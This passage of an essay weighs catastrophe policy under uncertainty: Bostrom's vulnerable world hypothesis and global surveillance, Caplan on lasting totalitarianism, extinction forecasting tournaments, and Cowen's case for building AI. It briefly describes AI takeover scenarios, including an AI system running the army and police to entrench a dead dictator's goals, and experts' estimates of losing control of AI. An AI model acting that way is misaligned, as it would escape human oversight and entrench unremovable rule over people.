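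They also defend settling for acceptable results, rather than choosing the plan that is best in the most cases, by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 40 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax alone and 60 percent prefer a tax with a subsidy. If someone splits the combined policy into versions with a large and a small subsidy, each may get 30 percent, and the tax alone wins with 40. When voters can approve of every policy they find acceptable, the split doesn't reduce support for the combined policy. Since officials can divide almost any policy into versions, a good rule shouldn't depend on how they do it.

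This defence works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed standard. RAND's usual measure, regret, compares each policy with the others available, so adding a new option can still change which of the old ones ranks highest. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A planet too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but every policy's regret would be zero. They admit that other voting methods need no such standard, and that nobody has yet been able to observe whether robust satisficing leads to better decisions over the long run.

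A fixed standard also works poorly when extinction is possible, because the rule counts failures regardless of how bad they are. A plan that ends in extinction in 5 percent of futures would rank above one that costs slightly too much in 10 percent. Kavka's principle has the same fault when some disasters are much worse than others. Analysts could set the standard at human survival instead, but the rule would then rate a free society and a permanent tyranny as equally acceptable.

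## Global surveillance: Bostrom's proposal for a vulnerable world

A rule that counts only survival does little harm in climate policy, because nobody expects a carbon tax to end in permanent tyranny. The rule is much more dangerous when the policy is to watch everyone on Earth. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom considered that policy as a defence against inventions that would let almost anyone commit mass murder. He argued that general protection would require both policing that stops nearly every serious attack in advance and a world authority that governments can't defy. Such policing and such an authority could also help a tyrant.

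### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than careful policy.

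Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Police could have confiscated glass and batteries but would have missed some. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone they catch with the materials.

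Ordinary law enforcement fails here because it relies on deterrence, and a few people can't be deterred. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people today.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

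- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. That would be worse than both world wars together but far short of extinction. He chose this threshold because he thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent such a disaster. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the disaster is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

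### Four kinds of vulnerability and four remedies

Easy nukes are only one way in which an invention could be a black ball.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people with unusual motives can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Whichever state attacks first can destroy its rival's weapons and escape retaliation | Global governance |
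| Worse global warming | Billions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, in a climate several times more sensitive than ours | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into another form of matter | More caution, if every laboratory shows it |

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable. One is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing particular lines of work, such as the development of cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, while speeding up protective ones.

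Another is to change people's motives, but this would have to work on almost everyone. Imagine that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that devastating the world could take anywhere from one to 10,000 of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of users then prevents disaster only if devastating the world takes more than 5,000 people, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

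That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks the world would need both for some inventions. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom calls it a "freedom tag", and both names are deliberately Orwellian. Software interprets the sound and video as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People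 may remove the tag only in places that already have enough sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a hypothetical figure rather than an estimate of what the equipment would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly over 1 percent of world output at market exchange rates and under 1 percent after adjusting for local prices. He adds that lower spending on crime might cover the cost.

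The financial cost would probably matter less than the harm to innocent people. Where monitoring is incomplete, governments might lock people up on weak suspicion instead. Bostrom expects that after easily made nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason for the scheme, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. Critics often treat it as a recommendation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people with unpopular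 beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity. A world government captured by a harmful ideology, he adds, might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Bostrom thinks waiting for a black ball to appear before building the surveillance system could be fatal. Compton's physicists could wait safely because their calculations could not ignite anything. But a blogger might explain how to turn last week's laboratory result into a weapon, leaving the authorities only days or hours to respond, and the system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

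Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use it. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse project begun in a panic. That could happen, but the same argument would justify almost any power that frightened people might later demand.

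Smaller steps carry much less governance risk. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms. Bostrom supports measures like these but warns that they protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

### What ended past tyrannies

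The economist Bryan Caplan had already examined the opposite danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He considered whether a totalitarian government, which demands complete obedience from everyone it rules, could take over the world and last.

The worst totalitarian regimes did not last long, as Caplan noted in extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005). Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks the important question is whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

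He answers that a totalitarian state can outlive its founder only if later leaders keep the founder's beliefs. To keep up with freer rivals, however, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may weaken those beliefs. A state that shuts out foreign influence avoids this problem but falls behind its rivals.

A world government would not face the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with. Hook had made a similar point against Russell's view that tyrannies end in time. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that freer countries set an example, as the West did for eastern Europe before Communism fell there. People under a single government would have no such example.

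Technology might also remove the problem of succession by keeping the same ruler alive. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018), Caplan said that if Stalin's attempts to become immortal had worked, there would be an 80 percent chance that he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who hopes for a much longer life himself, disagreed.

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes three steps that global lock-in would require. First, a totalitarian regime would have to arise, which is likely enough, since about half of all countries are autocracies of some kind. It would then have to dominate much of the world, either by force or by taking over a great power or a world government. Finally, it would have to entrench itself against the three things that have ended such regimes before: foreign competition, resistance at home and the death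 of leaders.

Advanced AI might weaken all three. It could give one state an overwhelming military lead and watch the population for signs of revolt. After the dictator died, an AI system in control of the army and the police could go on pursuing the dictator's goals, with error correction to stop those goals from changing. But new technology can also help people share information and organise resistance, and most other governments would have strong reasons to stop a regime that tried this.

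### Comparing the guesses

On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate from the chapter, a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledged the "guesswork" involved. Nobody has observed a world government, so the figure is an estimate in Knight's sense, with no better foundation than most estimates of extinction risk.

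80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent. This roughly agrees with the guess of 5 percent over ten centuries, which is about half a percent per century if spread evenly. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 80,000 Hours figure depends on another guess, a 5 percent chance that a dictator who had the means and tried would succeed. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, considered the more relevant case in which a world government already exists, and guessed that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would then be "far less than 50%", which could mean 30 percent or 1 percent.

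Expected-value calculations can make even tiny risks look enormous. Caplan considers a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people, which amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, and values its removal at $70 billion. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) also counts future generations. He calculates that if humanity could otherwise last a million years with eight billion people alive at a time, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But a permanent tyranny would blight those same lives, so anyone who uses Huemer's number against extinction has to use it against tyranny too. The number therefore doesn't settle the choice, which depends on how much a world authority would lower the probability of extinction and raise the probability of tyranny.

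If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world authority with a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is worth that risk only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 10 percentage points. But the authority might guard only against devastation as Bostrom defines it, which includes a disaster that kills 15 percent of humanity. The survivors might recover within a few generations. If such a disaster is less than a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny, the authority isn't worth its risk even when the disaster is otherwise certain. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes his hypothesis easier to believe but weakens the case for a world authority.

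### Whether a world government would add to extinction risk

Some critics go further than Caplan and argue that a powerful world government could make extinction more likely. Governments have committed many of history's largest mass killings, often against their own people. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world government would need to keep its power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush opponents and to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich a rival group.

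A world authority would also need dangerous technology of its own. Bostrom mentions that it might keep some nuclear weapons after countries had given theirs up, in case one tried to rearm. His monitoring system also depends on AI that watches everyone and can summon armed police. Rulers who feared revolt might search for even more destructive weapons while forbidding everyone else to study defences against them.

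The critics also doubt that a government with the power to prevent disasters would use it well. Many governments still subsidise fossil fuels, although nothing outside their borders forces them to. A world government would presumably face similar lobbies.

They would rather let invention proceed quickly, because it also produces antidotes. Vaccines and better masks might protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance. But speed helps less than they suggest. If an urn of 100 inventions contains one black ball and its only antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that both come out together is about 9 percent, which raises the chance of safety only to about 55 percent.

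Bostrom's defenders reply that even discovering a dangerous technology and its defence together may not be enough, because an attacker has to use a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere. They also accuse the critics of attacking a plan that Bostrom only analyses, and point out that strong powers could be temporary and limited to particular dangers. This last point is the most useful, but temporary powers require some way to make a government give them up once the danger has passed.

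Part of the dispute is about definitions. Defenders of the proposal say a virus isn't a black ball if masks or vaccines could contain it. That is correct, but it makes the need for something like surveillance true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether any black ball exists.

The critics argue persuasively that a world government would create new ways for humanity to go extinct. They haven't shown that these outnumber the ones it would remove, such as wars between states and arms races. But their argument does show that surveillance doesn't simply exchange extinction risk for governance risk. Extinction and bad governance are both possible with or without surveillance, and McMahan made a similar point about deterrence.

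### Looking for evidence before a disaster

A black ball would prove the hypothesis too late to act on it, and fully disproving it would require emptying the urn without finding one. The record so far is less informative than it looks, because what it implies depends heavily on one's starting assumptions. Someone who starts by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely, and then sees 1,000 safe inventions, should still expect a 50 percent chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000. Someone who starts with an even chance that the urn contains no black balls, and otherwise agrees, should expect a chance of about one in 2,000. Inventions are also not random draws, since later ones build on earlier ones and may be more powerful.

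Other civilizations, if they exist, would be a second source of evidence. Nielsen (2023) opens some notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about why we see no sign of them. One explanation is that advanced civilizations destroy themselves, but Sagan thought that conclusion premature. The lack of any sign would fit just as well with intelligent life hardly ever beginning.

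Studying one technology at a time is more promising. Bostrom notes that civilization would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if the same team could make a virus that killed billions. Biologists can investigate how much skill, time and special equipment such a virus would take, and whether those requirements are falling. They might find a limit that rules out the worst cases, as the Los Alamos physicists did for nitrogen. If they found that small teams were close to succeeding, that would support strict controls on the technology before anyone had died, though it would be little evidence about the other technologies in the urn.

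The search is itself dangerous, because someone could learn how to devastate the world from a study of how it might be done. Bostrom calls this an "information hazard". Researchers could keep their results secret, but the public would then have to accept extraordinary powers on evidence it couldn't check. Secrecy also made it harder for scientists who knew better to challenge General Groves's bad forecast of the Soviet bomb.

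Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise the question of who should judge such evidence as part of a wider criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the most influential approach to studying existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) relies on an unrepresentative moral outlook and vague definitions, neglects methods from other fields of risk assessment, and recommends dangerous remedies. Bostrom's definition of devastation is unusually exact, so the charge of vagueness hardly applies to it. The charge about moral outlook is harder to answer, because people cannot work out from measurements of a virus how much freedom to give up for protection from it. Cremer and Kemp want that judgment made more democratically. A majority could still choose badly, but the people who would wear the tags would have had a say in the decision.

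## Forecasting extinction: what tournaments and track records show

People who had to vote on Bostrom's tags would want to know how likely the disaster was. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that some people, whom he calls superforecasters, are consistently good at estimating the probability of political and economic events a year or two away. If they could estimate the probability of extinction as accurately, they would turn much of the Knightian uncertainty about technology into risk.

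### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other possible causes of catastrophe.

Participants began by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later they mixed the groups so that each side could try to persuade the other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

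The headline figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the full report breaks them down by cause.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

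The two groups' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war when measured in percentage points. But the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear extinction (about 7 to 1) as for AI extinction (about 8 to 1), so the disagreement was partly about extinction in general.

The organisers had hoped that debate would narrow the gap, but the two groups hardly moved. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that they should have converged on good predictions by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found it puzzling that people with money at stake could exchange millions of words over several months and still not converge.

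Some participants later gave ordinary reasons. One had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the question by then. Another thought comment threads were the wrong place for complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

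The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who signed up and who stayed.

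The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect on the tournament was much smaller, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would lower an estimate of 1 percent to 0.001 percent.

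In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

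An official who wanted a single figure would have to choose how to average the two estimates. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equal errors, is about 1.5 percent. The choice of method would decide whether a policy with a break-even probability of 5 percent passed.

### Three years later

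By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

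The experts were more accurate there, but less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters had.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about extinction.

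Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. We can learn little about extinction from their success, because a prediction each year that humanity will survive to the next is correct until the year humanity goes extinct.

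Trends can break suddenly, as one did in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal AI models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. At the old pace, mathematicians would have resolved fewer than one in that time.

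This is strong evidence that forecasts of AI's abilities can be far too low. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a sceptic can accept that AI will become very capable and still doubt that it will kill everyone. The tournament's most and least worried participants had agreed on most of 45 shorter-run indicators, so results on those indicators can't do much to settle their disagreement. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One of the questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

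### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

Extinction forecasts usually cover several decades, and evidence about accuracy over such periods is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found many too vague to grade. Even a precise forecast can be hard to judge. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up 55 percent from 1975. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, which made the forecast roughly 4 percent too high. But it included no probability or margin of error, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster was overconfident. Open Philanthropy adds that the data needed to check a forecast may no longer exist when its target date arrives.

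Holden Karnofsky was more encouraged in *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022), which examined predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Their successes suggest that long-range prediction isn't hopeless. But a list of hits and misses can't show whether events given a 1 percent chance happen 1 percent of the time, and policy on extinction depends on that kind of accuracy.

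Forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 allow a better test. He asked specialists and other forecasters for the probabilities of events 5, 10 and 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines the forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

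When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a country more than an even chance of openly going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the other forecasters. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes, however, were no more accurate than anyone else, and as the forecast period lengthened, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation.

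Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made success more likely by asking easy questions in a calm period of history. A country that wants a nuclear bomb also has to build reactors or enrichment plants, which outsiders can often detect years in advance, and forecasters can study the countries that have already built one. Someone forecasting extinction from a new technology has no comparable warning signs or past cases to study.

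In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war. The proliferation specialists put it at 11 percent over 25 years, and the others put it at 18 percent. The two groups almost agreed on the risk over 100 years, at 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group was more accurate on proliferation barely narrows the uncertainty about nuclear war before 2097.

### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models in September.

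Some people who work on the technology are much more alarmed than the panel. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported Hubinger's personal estimate. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave his view at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Two months earlier, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) had quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

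| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 2% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 6% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Human extinction, as the institute reports it | The next few decades | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
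| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High" |

These estimates differ partly because they describe different events. Amodei said things might go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. An AI takeover might leave people alive under rulers they could never remove, so Christiano's warning concerns governance risk as well as extinction risk.

Different definitions can't explain the whole spread. If the risk is constant, Hubinger's figure means more than 1 percent a year. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent over 78 years, or about 0.005 percent a year. That is about 200 times lower for the same outcome, though they made their forecasts before the recent advances.

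MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent, so the two groups can hardly have meant the same thing by "catastrophe".

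The panel's answers also depended heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance if progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The mathematical results are a reason to give the rapid case more weight, which would raise the overall forecast even if nobody changed their estimate for either case.

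The AI models' forecasts are harder to interpret. In July 2026 one model matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, so the models have real skill. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, a much narrower spread than among people. But the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement may only reflect the assumptions in that writing.

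### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a war a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 if the war doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an event is *p* but reports *f*. The expected score is

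*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. So the forecaster does best by reporting *p*.

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to record the first term. Only (1 − *p*)*f*² remains, and that is lowest when *f* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. As long as anyone is alive to compare the scores, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of zero will beat one who gave it 6 percent. Cash prizes have the same problem, because nobody can collect one after extinction.

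Forecasters' scores can depend heavily on a single event, such as a nuclear war that leaves survivors. The proliferation specialists scored better than the other forecasters because no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2022. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme dangers. If the event happens, the penalty is −ln *f*, where *f* is the forecast probability. That is 2.3 for a forecast of 10 percent, 4.6 for 1 percent and 6.9 for 0.1 percent. The Brier penalties for those forecasts are 0.81, 0.98 and almost 1, so the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Logarithmic scoring gives people a good reason not to dismiss a disaster that some of them will survive, but like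 any other score, it can't penalize anyone after extinction.

The tournament tried to get round this by paying bonuses to people who could predict the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But someone can accurately predict others' forecasts even if everyone has misjudged the danger. The two kinds of forecast are also easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute, which announced the expert panel in *Introducing LEAP*, later had to correct its account of one question because it had reported panellists' predictions of each other's opinions as probabilities of the outcomes.

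*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the accuracy people achieve in tournaments depends on narrow questions with exact definitions, which is a reason to doubt that skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. For example, the panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Skill at interpreting such rules is little help in imagining an unknown route to extinction.

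Smaller disasters offer a more useful test because people will be able to check the forecasts. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Many such accidents would suggest that developers have poor control of their systems, which should raise estimates of worse outcomes, although nobody knows by how much.

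*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range numbers resemble opinion polls more than forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the best available evidence on future biological catastrophes, while accepting that its forecasts may be wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argues that people will keep discussing these dangers anyway, so it is useful to record their forecasts and see how they change.

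The forecasts are a valuable record of opinion, and they show that belief in near-certain doom or near-certain safety is a minority view among people who have studied the question. But they don't turn uncertainty about extinction into risk. The range from 0.12 to 20 percent shows only where opinions lie. The true probability could be outside it, so the range isn't bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's sense. No theory limits what a future technology can do in the way that nuclear physics limited how readily nitrogen could fuse.

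### Whether tyranny is easier to forecast

Forecasters of tyranny have many past cases to study. The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy* cites figures from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems. Of 27 democracies that had begun to move towards autocracy, only 9 were still democracies at the end of 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany. The median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index by 2040. Giving each country an independent 12 percent chance would produce about the same figure. Some panellists argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

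These forecasts still depend on which democracies the forecaster uses for comparison. V-Dem's figure suggests that a democracy already in decline has about a two-in-three chance of failing, but a forecaster who looks only at large, rich democracies since 1945 will find almost no failures. The forecasts can at least improve with practice, because people will be alive in 2040 to check them and will probably have many smaller changes of government to learn from before then.

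Past cases are little help in forecasting a tyranny that technology makes permanent. Caplan put the chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny at 5 percent, and he said openly that this was a guess.

Suppose that the chance of a tyranny with worldwide power is between 10 and 20 percent, and that the chance of such a regime becoming permanent is between 0.1 and 50 percent. The chance of permanent world tyranny is then between 0.01 and 10 percent. Even if historians could prove that the first figure was exactly 15 percent, the range would still be 0.015 to 7.5 percent. Better knowledge of ordinary tyranny would hardly narrow the range, because nearly all the uncertainty is about permanence.

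Forecasts of lock-in, meaning a world dictatorship that lasts forever, have a similar scoring limit. A revolution could prove such a forecast wrong, but people living under the dictatorship could never confirm it, because even after 50 years they would not know whether the regime would last forever.

The panel's figures do not show whether permanent tyranny is likelier than extinction. Assuming rapid progress, the panel gave a 25 percent chance of two large democracies failing by 2040 and a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. But voters or rebels might restore a failed democracy within a generation, and most people would survive such a catastrophe. Forecasters have no past cases of human extinction or permanent world tyranny, the two outcomes nobody could reverse. Tyranny, the lesser danger, is therefore likelier and better understood than extinction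 only if it is the kind that has ended before.

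## Artificial intelligence: whether ignorance favours going ahead

Forecasters have no reliable estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, but governments still have to decide whether to let companies build more powerful systems. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the American economist Tyler Cowen accepted that nobody can foresee the result and argued for going ahead anyway.

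### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, compared AI with the printing press, which helped bring about both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology, or even the medium-run ones.
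2. Every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is therefore improbable.
3. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
4. AI offers immense benefits. If Americans hold back, China will shape the technology instead, because governments won't cooperate.
5. So Americans "should take the plunge".

Cowen adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working future society, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimistic. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

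If stability is ending anyway, every option is risky, but it doesn't follow that the options are equally risky. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that we are leaving the ground whatever we do. But passengers who have to fly would still want to know which plane is safer.

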